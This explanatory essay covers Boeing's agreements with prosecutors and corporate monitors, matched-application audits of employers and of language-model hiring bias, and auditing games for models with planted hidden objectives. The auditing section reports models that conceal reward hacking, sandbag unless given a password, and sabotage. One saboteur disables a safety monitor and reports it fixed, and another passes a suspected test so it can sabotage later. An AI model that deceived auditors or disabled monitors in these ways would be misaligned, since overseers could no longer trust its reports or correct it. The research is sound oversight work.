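In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted to conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It also promised to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud. It had to meet prosecutors every quarter and, over three years, send them at least three reports based on its own tests of that programme.

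The Department said it did not require a monitor because the misconduct was neither widespread nor the work of senior managers, and because other Boeing employees had told the truth to part of the FAA. These are reasonable grounds for believing that few people had lied, but they give little indication of whether Boeing could reliably check its own records, which later became the problem.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. When the 2021 agreement came out, Deccan Herald reported that his lawyers had denied he misled regulators. He had not signed the agreement, and Boeing's admissions did not bind him. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of wire fraud.

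The verdict was awkward because Boeing had accepted guilt based on the conduct of two employees. A jury had now acquitted one of them of related charges, and prosecutors never charged the other. A company can decide that a settlement costs less than a trial and admit to facts that its former employees dispute. The trial led to no monitoring, but it tested part of the government's account in public, which none of the agreements did.

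In January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's 2021 agreement ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed the panel for repairs and failed to refit its bolts, and investigators found no record of the removal. In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement.

The Department complained that Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud programme to the factory records it relied on when telling the FAA that an aircraft was safe to fly. It did not accuse Boeing of repeating the MCAS deception. Boeing's staff had sent in hundreds of reports about the "stamps" workers use to confirm that they have finished a task properly. The company responded with training but did not sufficiently test whether the training worked. At its South Carolina factory, some workers had stamped work as complete when it was not. Boeing had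 also received many reports that workers were removing parts without creating the required record.

Boeing could therefore have had an approved policy, a compliance officer and a full set of stamps while work on an aircraft was unfinished. The Gujarat factories similarly had certified audits full of invented readings. Prosecutors received Boeing's reports throughout the three years, but the reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Boeing left the problems out or prosecutors failed to act on them.

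In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years of probation and accept an independent monitor, in a deal that was later rejected. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*, the Justice Department would advertise the monitor's position publicly and pick six candidates from the proposals it received. The crash victims' families worried about how much influence Boeing would have over the final choice.

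Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. He objected to "marginalizing the Court in the selection and monitoring of the independent monitor", as quoted in OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024), and to a clause requiring the choice of monitor to follow the Department's diversity policy. Law professors interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) thought he had gone further than he needed to.

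His objection about the court's role is more persuasive. Todd Haugh, a professor of business law, pointed out that the monitor could not have asked the court for help if Boeing ignored its recommendations, as Legal Dive reports. The monitor would have depended on the same prosecutors who had supervised the 2021 agreement.

**The 2025 agreement.** The rejection led to weaker supervision. In May 2025 the Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing if it met new conditions for about two years. Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million penalty, pay the families $444.5 million (about $1.3 million for each person killed), and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

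A compliance consultant replaced the monitor. Boeing proposes one candidate, whom the Department can refuse only for lack of expertise or independence. The consultant helps Boeing test its anti-fraud programme and writes at least two reports for the Department. It may not review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions, which remain the FAA's responsibility. Boeing can decline the consultant's recommendations but must tell the Department why. Boeing may not retaliate against the consultant, though, or employ it for two years afterwards, and the consultant must report apparent crimes directly to prosecutors.

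### The families in court

Non-prosecution agreements usually come before any charge and need no judge's approval (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). The charge against Boeing had been pending since 2021, so the Department needed O'Connor's permission to drop it. But the Department had already signed the agreement, which would bar it from prosecuting Boeing even if he refused. The families called this an attempt to get around judicial review.

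O'Connor allowed the dismissal in November 2025 but criticised the deal at length. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that prosecutors had first insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, and now expected it to do so with a consultant of its own choosing. He agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But under binding precedent, a judge may not refuse a dismissal because he thinks the prosecutor has misjudged the public interest. To refuse, O'Connor would have needed evidence of bad faith or inadequate reasons, or a violation of the victims' rights.

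The families also challenged the secrecy of the 2021 negotiations. When a representative contacted the Department in February 2020, it told him that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was false. The Department later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. O'Connor ruled in 2023 that the Department had violated the families' right to be consulted, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

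The Fifth Circuit appeals court turned down the families' first challenge in December 2023 because it came too early. When the court considered the 2021 agreement again in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), it rejected the families' complaint as moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. It also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 deal and that it had no authority to review the dismissal of the case against Boeing. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused a rehearing in May 2026. No court gave the families a remedy, although they had won a ruling that the Department broke the law.

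### Agreements or trials

The Department argued that the 2025 agreement secured payments and reforms at once and avoided the risk of losing at trial, according to a filing quoted by ch-aviation (2025). An agreement can also spare people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen's conviction put thousands of employees out of work before the Supreme Court reversed it, and a conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts. Some of the victims' families supported the 2025 agreement.

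O'Connor called the prosecutors' risk of losing "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession and promised not to dispute it. The confession did make the risk small, though not zero, since a jury had acquitted the pilot at the centre of the case. O'Connor also thought the acquittal mattered little because the case against Boeing concerned its corporate culture. That description fits the 2024 finding of breach better than the original charge, which concerned two pilots and which prosecutors had described as an isolated matter.

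The families argued that Boeing had bought its way out of a conviction. The size of the penalty partly supports this. Prosecutors estimated that Boeing saved $243.6 million through the deception, because airlines did not need simulator training, and the 2021 penalty was the same amount. Because the penalty F equaled the gain g, the condition pF > g could not hold even if detection were certain. The second penalty doubled F, which would deter a company that expected a better than even chance of being caught. Including all the compensation raises the total to about $3.2 billion and lowers the required chance to about 8%, although the compensation could include money Boeing had already paid the airlines.

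A trial would also have let the families hear witnesses explain how information about MCAS moved through the company. The published facts, which Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated, concentrate on two pilots. But a trial on the same charge might have covered little more, and a conviction would not have guaranteed a better monitor.

### Whether corporate monitors prevent repeat offences

There is little good evidence on whether monitors make companies less likely to offend again. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of how well its deferred and non-prosecution agreements worked. In 2021 the Department estimated that between 10% and 20% of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. Repeat offences are therefore common, but the estimate doesn't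 measure whether monitors reduce them.

Comparing companies with and without monitors could easily mislead, because prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least. Suppose 40% of high-risk companies would offend again without a monitor, and a monitor halves this to 20%. If 15% of the low-risk companies without monitors offend again, the monitored companies will still look worse. Monitors may also uncover offences that would otherwise stay hidden, which would further raise the recorded rate among monitored companies.

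Researchers could correct for some of this if they knew what monitors found and recommended and how the companies responded, but most monitors' reports are secret. In 2017 a federal appeals court reversed an order to release a report on the bank HSBC, ruling that it was not a court document the public had a right to see. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez has argued that the outcomes of monitorships should be public.

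The Department says it keeps reports under the Boeing agreements secret because they may contain confidential business information, and because publishing them could discourage cooperation or interfere with investigations. These are good reasons to withhold some details, but weaker reasons to withhold every finding. A summary could give the number of recommendations, how many the company rejected and whether a later test found the same fault. Boeing's consultant must submit a final report at least 30 days before the 2025 agreement ends, and only the Department can release it without Boeing's consent.

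## Matched job applications: testing employers, then language models

Prosecutors could charge Boeing partly because its pilots had put what they knew in writing. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race seldom leaves such a record, and may sincerely believe that race had nothing to do with it. A correspondence audit can detect discrimination without relying on the employer's records or stated reasons. Researchers write fictitious job applications, vary one attribute at random, usually the applicant's name, and count how many replies each version gets. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the name. Researchers now run the same test on language models that screen CVs.

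### A callback gap in Boston and Chicago

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one black and one white, to apply for the same job in person. But the actors differed in more than race, and they knew the purpose of the study, which may have affected how they behaved at interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending CVs instead of actors. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker CVs to each. Within each pair of similar quality, they randomly gave one CV a name common among black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh.

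They sent 2,435 CVs with each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck if someone repeated the experiment, is

√(0.0965 × 0.9035 / 2,435 + 0.0645 × 0.9355 / 2,435) ≈ 0.0078,

or 0.78 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.7 to 4.7 points. If names made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than once in 20,000 experiments. The formula treats every CV as independent, which isn't quite right when four go to the same employer, but Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that the result survives a correction for this.

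Employers that described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" in their advertisements treated black applicants no better than other employers did. A stronger CV raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The method is limited because it measures callbacks rather than job offers, and because a name may suggest social class as well as race. To check for the effect of class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the typical education of mothers of children with that name, and found little relationship.

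### Eighty-three thousand applications to 108 companies

The Boston and Chicago experiment showed discrimination in a labour market, but not which employers were responsible. To find out, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, so that one prejudiced manager could not determine the company's result. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one black and one white name, with a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion.

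Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points (standard error 0.17). This is smaller than the gap reported in 2004, but the studies cover different kinds of employer, so the comparison does not show that discrimination declined.

Discrimination varied widely between companies. Estimates for individual companies would differ by chance even if all of them behaved identically, so Kline and colleagues subtracted that variation. The remaining standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that black applicants lost to discrimination.

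Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so men and women received the same number of contacts on average. The gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

### Why it is harder to accuse one company

We can learn very little about an employer from its responses to four CVs. In the 2004 experiment, 83% of advertisements led to no callbacks. White applicants received more callbacks at 111 employers and black applicants at 46. A manager who called Emily but not Lakisha may have preferred Emily's CV, and the 46 results in the other direction suggest that callbacks often differed for reasons other than race.

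Even a thousand applications may not be enough. Across the whole 2022 experiment, the average gap was about twelve times its standard error. But for a single company the standard error was typically around 2 points, so a company with an average gap would be only about one standard error from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need a standard error of about 0.75. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so that would take

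1,000 × (2 / 0.75)² ≈ 7,000 applications

to one company. Few companies advertise enough suitable jobs, and those that do might notice.

Even if none of the 108 companies discriminated, testing each at the 5% level would flag about five of them on average. Kline and colleagues therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that do not discriminate.

1. For each company they calculated a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the company treated both groups alike.
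2. They estimated how many companies did not discriminate. Such companies should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45% of them should fall above 0.55. Their estimate corresponds to 19 companies above that line, and 19 / 0.45 gives about 42 companies at most.
3. They chose a cut-off. With a p-value of 0.0257 or less as the criterion, 42 innocent companies would produce about 42 × 0.0257 = 1.1 false accusations. The criterion picked out 23 companies, so the expected false share was about 1.1 / 23, or just under 5%.

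Other reasonable calculations flag between 20 and 35 companies. The 23 companies account for nearly 40% of the contacts that black applicants lost, and they include six of the eight car dealers and car-service companies in the experiment. The largest gap was 9.5 points, which the researchers adjusted down to 8.4 because the most extreme result in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

This is good evidence for a regulator deciding whom to investigate. It is weaker evidence against any particular company near the cut-off, since roughly one of the 23 is probably innocent and nobody knows which. Kline and colleagues think it is unclear whether such statistics alone could be enough to win a discrimination case. The experiment also cannot show whether a real applicant missed out on an interview because of her race.

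In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) later turned the estimates into grades for 97 of the companies. They gave two companies different grades only when they were fairly confident which one discriminated more. They expected their preferred version, which has four grades, to put about 5% of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than black applicants. They withheld the companies' names from the 2023 version, pending peer review.

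### The same test on language models

The same experiment can test a language model instead of an employer. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that 2024 studies by Wilson and Caliskan and by An and colleagues found that names affected models' hiring decisions. Results for newer models differ from those findings and from one another.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of candidates who differed only in name, matched them to 6,006 real American job postings, and asked each model to answer yes or no on whether to advance each candidate to a telephone interview. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

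With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14, the two candidates received different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only the white name received a yes in 953 of them, and only the black name in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points,

almost exactly the average that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points in the case of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, and four had no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

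| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for black names | 2.12 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models to counter the bias in their training text, overcorrected, and then moved closer to neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models fit this account. The gap was 2.12 points in favor of white names in 2023, 0.61 points in favor of black names in 2024, and roughly zero in 2026. But the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any developer trained its models, so the explanation is a guess.

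Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap in either direction. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate applicants, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black and white names was 0.2 points, and its interval included zero and excluded anything above about half a point.

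A null result is only informative if the test could have found a bias. To check whether theirs could, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Their null result is therefore stronger evidence against large biases in these tests than against small ones.

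The age of the models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran's half-point limit applies to the average of five models, so Qwen's own gap could be larger. The materials also differed, with one study using thousands of job postings and the other using 12 basic CVs for hiring, each under 40 names.

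*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues of more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which leading models gave lower scores to black men and higher scores to black women. A study that reported only the overall racial gap could miss these opposite biases, just as the average for men and women hid what individual employers were doing.

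### When the test itself changes the result

Vohra and Ravikiran tested a possible reason for these conflicts. In an earlier experiment on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. This reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or triage, but the order of the list did affect the rankings. In lists of four applicants, the first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any racial group in the same rankings.

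An auditor can also create an apparent bias by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the hiring tests, black applicants' ratings seemed to fall sharply. This happened because, in this smaller sample, black and white names had appeared on different CVs. When they compared ratings for the same CVs, the difference almost disappeared.

Language models may also recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which complicates the results. Kline and colleagues could space out their applications so that employers did not notice them, but four identical CVs in one request are an obvious test. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without that being suggested to them. They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. The models may have done so because they recognised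 the test, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, and a tie is a sensible answer for identical CVs. The experiment could not separate the two explanations. When the researchers varied the quality of the CVs to disguise the test, the models volunteered that it was one only 2% of the time, so only the disguised rankings are informative.

### Attributing a gap to a model and to a hiring decision

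An auditor can attribute a gap to one model far more easily than to one company, because a model can be queried thousands of times at little cost, changing only the name. The 95% interval for GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.3 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 4 points for a typical company in the 2022 experiment. The auditor can also resubmit a single application under another name.

One changed answer still doesn't prove racial bias. In 443 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to the application with the black name and no to the one with the white name, so some of its decisions evidently depended on names for reasons that had little to do with a general preference for white candidates. An auditor needs to test many names and CVs to distinguish a racial pattern from arbitrary reactions to particular names. Even then, an auditor with only black-box access can show that the pattern exists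 but can't identify what in the model produces it.

A result for a language model also applies more narrowly than a result for a company, because a developer can replace a model overnight. Racial gaps at the 108 employers were fairly stable over the study's five waves of applications, whereas OpenAI's successive models had gaps in opposite directions. It is less clear how much results depend on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran found no measurable effect from two alternative wordings, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier hiring study in which the preference for white over Hispanic applicants depended on the prompt. It also cites evidence that models discriminate by dialect alone, which a test that changes only names would not detect.

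A small bias in a model's scores can matter more when an employer shortlists fewer applicants. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the model gives one group an average advantage of 0.04 standard deviations, about the size of the statistically doubtful advantage for black names in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings. If the employer shortlists 56% of applicants, that group's chance of being shortlisted rises by about 3%. If it shortlists only 1%, the chance rises by about 11%. A test in which the model approves more than half of the candidates may therefore understate the effect at a company with hundreds of applicants for each job.

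A recruiter may correct the model's bias or pass it on. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the system was moderately biased. Human review may therefore be a weak safeguard, although a bad choice matters less to people in an experiment than to a recruiter who has to work with the person hired.

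To measure the combined effect of the language-model software, the company's settings and the recruiters who read the output, an auditor would have to send matched applications to the employer itself, as Kline and colleagues did. But the number of jobs the company advertises would again limit the auditor, who would need thousands of applications to detect an average-sized gap.

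## Blind audits of a language model with a planted objective

An auditor who sends a language model matched job applications knows what she is looking for. Her task is harder if the model may have an unwanted aim that nobody can identify for her. Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors can find such aims. One group trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and another group tries to discover it. The first group can then check the second group's answers, which nobody can do after an audit of an ordinary model.

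### Four teams and one model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards answers) and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four human teams investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

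Three successes in four attempts are encouraging but consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the game could not show how often auditors wrongly flag models that have no hidden objective. That rate matters a great deal if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has one, and auditors detect it 75% of the time but also flag 10% of the models without one. Only about 7% of the flagged models would then have a hidden objective.

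Collecting more data with human auditors is hard because few people have the skills and nobody can repeat an audit after learning the planted objective. An AI agent can repeat the audit from scratch as often as researchers like.

### Automated auditors

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported how an AI agent did in the game that Marks had given to people. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals, but it found the objective in only 13% of attempts. One weakness was that it tended to stick to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts succeeded independently, ten of them would include at least one right answer 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to identify it.

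Searching the training data and using tools to examine the model's internals were both key to winning the game. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the AI agent, so the success rate may be inflated.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test from 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of the model. The behaviours included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One of each pair received stronger training against admitting to the behaviour.

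The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model, submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts at every model with each set of tools.

| What the AI agent could do | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | No | 35.5% |
| Also give it many pieces of raw text to continue | No | 58.0% |
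| Also have it write the user's next message in many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Also write the start of its answer to many questions | No | 51.6% |
| Also adjust its internals to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the auditor. When the AI agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often neglected these techniques, and in two-thirds of attempts it never used the option of giving the audited model raw text.

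Tools that examined or changed a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by three to four points. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

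The AI agent sometimes had good evidence and failed to understand it. One planted behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features picked out the format of competitive programming problems, but the AI agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. With the adjustment for honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the AI agent followed these false leads. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

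*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also reports that black-box techniques worked best. The researchers trained models to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective technique was to start a confession, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Tools that examined the models' internals also consistently helped the auditor, but not as much.

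### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors may also need to know what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. Deliberately doing badly on a test of these abilities is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a study of this behaviour by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

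One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers verify that the ability was still there. The other three did not underperform in this way. The team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to study the five models' answers and internals. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. Classifying every model as not sandbagging would have been right for three. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right.

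Coin tosses would produce one or fewer correct answers out of five about 19% of the time, so a single game cannot show that the auditors' methods were worse than guessing. But auditors can easily mistake odd but harmless behaviour for sandbagging, as this game showed. Most of the false accusations came from relying too heavily on the models' answers. Measurements of the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the odd habits caused false alarms in those measurements too.

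Training worked best. After the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it performed at its full ability. But some innocent models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way before measuring what they can do, because the measurement is then more reliable whether or not the model was sandbagging. They warn that the method may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on one that responds to a password.

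### Saboteurs that do not hide

Anthropic's auditors did much better in an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it from auditors, and added two versions that were not trained to sabotage. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and judged all five models correctly.

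In one conversation, an employee asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur removed the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so that the monitor could no longer detect anything, and reported that the problem was fixed.

The AI agent's summaries and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed some minor misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

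### Whether black-box access is enough

These results are relevant to a dispute about what auditors need to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine its weights and internal activity and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

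Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for an audit. An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. She cannot study parts of a system separately, such as the model and the filter that blocks some of its answers. Her choice of questions can bias the result, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass. Explanations based on outputs alone are often wrong, and they give engineers little help in fixing faults.

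Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejects all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She agrees that a black-box audit cannot locate a fault, but says that an audit only has to decide whether something is going wrong. She thinks engineers should find the cause, and that an auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a conflict of interest. Her company does not have to guess which inputs matter, because it uses all the historical data it can get on how a system treated real people. She does not care how the system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests.

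O'Neil is right that the audits she describes can find harm without access to an algorithm's weights. Records showing that a hospital's algorithm gives black patients worse care than equally sick white patients are enough. But those records come from the company, sometimes because a regulator has demanded them. They are arguably a form of outside-the-box access, so her practice is a poor argument for limiting auditors to sending questions.

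Her approach is weaker when the harm has not happened yet. A new model has no history, and tests can miss rare behaviour. If an auditor tests the model on n situations drawn at random from those it will meet and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 2,100 clean conversations, the model could still fail once in 700. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, she would need about three million conversations. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

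Someone claiming emergency authority told one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur correctly refused, but in its written reasoning it considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded a pass. How a system that pursues goals reasons can therefore matter even when it passes every test.

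Casper and colleagues are therefore right about rare failures and hidden abilities. In the sandbagging game, permission to train the models was the most useful form of access, and they count that as white-box. The other games give less support to the idea that examining a model's internals makes an audit rigorous. Black-box techniques found more of the planted behaviours in both AuditBench and the study of secret knowledge. An auditor with white-box access can use those techniques too, so the extra access should not hurt her unless it distracts her.

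Some of these black-box techniques also require more than an ordinary chat service offers. To write the start of a model's answer or have it produce the user's next message, an auditor must control the exact text the model receives, which the developer has to allow. So how much an auditor can discover depends partly on her contract with the developer. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditor had. This seems right whichever side one takes, because finding nothing after a few days of chat is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a search of the training data.

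### What a simplified account can reveal

Regulators often have to judge a complex model from a summary of it. The economics paper *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines what they can learn from such a summary. In the paper, a regulator (the principal) oversees a lender (the agent) that scores loan applicants with a formula too complex for her to examine in full. She sees only how the scores vary, on average, with a few characteristics. She can dictate what this summary shows, but the lender decides everything it leaves out.

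Suppose that 30% of applicants have used up most of the credit on their cards. The lender earns high fees from them and wants to raise their scores by 10 points relative to everyone else's. If the summary covers only past defaults, and these are unrelated to card use, the lender can add 7 points to the heavy users' scores and take 3 points from the others'. The average stays the same, because

0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0,

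and the summary looks exactly like an honest lender's. A summary of how scores vary with card use would expose the distortion, provided the regulator knows how they ought to vary.

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only a simple formula that she can check completely. Blattner and colleagues prove that she does better to allow the complex model and inspect a summary if

D < C.

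D is the average squared difference between the lender's preferred scores and hers, after removing whatever the summary captures. C is the average squared error from forcing her ideal scores into the simple formula.

In the example, a summary of past defaults leaves D = 0.3 × 7² + 0.7 × 3² = 21. Suppose heavy card users are riskier and should score 20 points lower than other applicants. A formula based only on past defaults ignores this, so C = 0.3 × 14² + 0.7 × 6² = 84. The complex model is better for the regulator, even though she has the wrong summary. If the lender wanted a distortion of 30 points, D would be 189 and the simple formula would be better. But if she asked for a summary of card use, D would fall to zero and she should allow the complex model. A ban on complexity therefore makes sense when the two sides disagree strongly and no short summary captures the disagreement.

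To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues built scoring models from about 300,000 credit files, with 518 variables for each borrower. They estimated race from names and addresses.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates between white and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple formula only | About 3.5 points |
| Complex model, with a summary of what drives scores in general | 0.9 points |
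| Complex model, with a summary of what differs between the groups | Close to zero |

The simple formula was also considerably worse than the complex models at predicting repayment. However, the researchers acted as the lender themselves, and a real lender might find ways around the summary that they did not consider.

A regulator who judges a lender only by its results again faces the problem of hidden action. As Blattner and colleagues note in an early draft, a high default rate may come from reckless lending or from a recession. A lender that expects punishment in both cases may protect itself by turning down good applicants.

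The model supports O'Neil insofar as an auditor who knows which harm she is looking for doesn't need a full explanation. But it assumes that the regulator knows where her interests and the lender's diverge, and in an auditing game the auditor has to find this out. AuditBench shows that an auditor can do worse when her evidence is mostly about the wrong behaviour. In one set-up, the AI agent could read ready-made test conversations, which mostly gave the audited model opportunities for serious sabotage. The agent then identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 when it just chatted with them.

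### Planted objectives and real ones

Auditors in these games mostly know that there is something to find, whereas a developer auditing a new model does not. It is also unclear whether a planted objective is easier or harder to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internals, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. But a model trained directly to behave badly need not reason about it first. Taylor and colleagues point out that auditors then cannot catch it by reading its written reasoning, whereas a model that had worked out a plan for itself might reveal the plan there.

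The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a clean audit of a real model should reassure anyone. Even if they did apply to real models, the reassurance could be slight. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden objective, and an auditor finds none. If the auditor detects such objectives 22% of the time, as in the hardest AuditBench cases, and never reports one that isn't there, the chance falls only to 8%. With the 58% success rate of the best tool, it falls to about 4.5%.

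Anthropic has also used its auditing AI agents on real models. The agents found notable behaviours in the Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, though it is not known how many others they missed.

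## Required audits of algorithms in New York and the European Union

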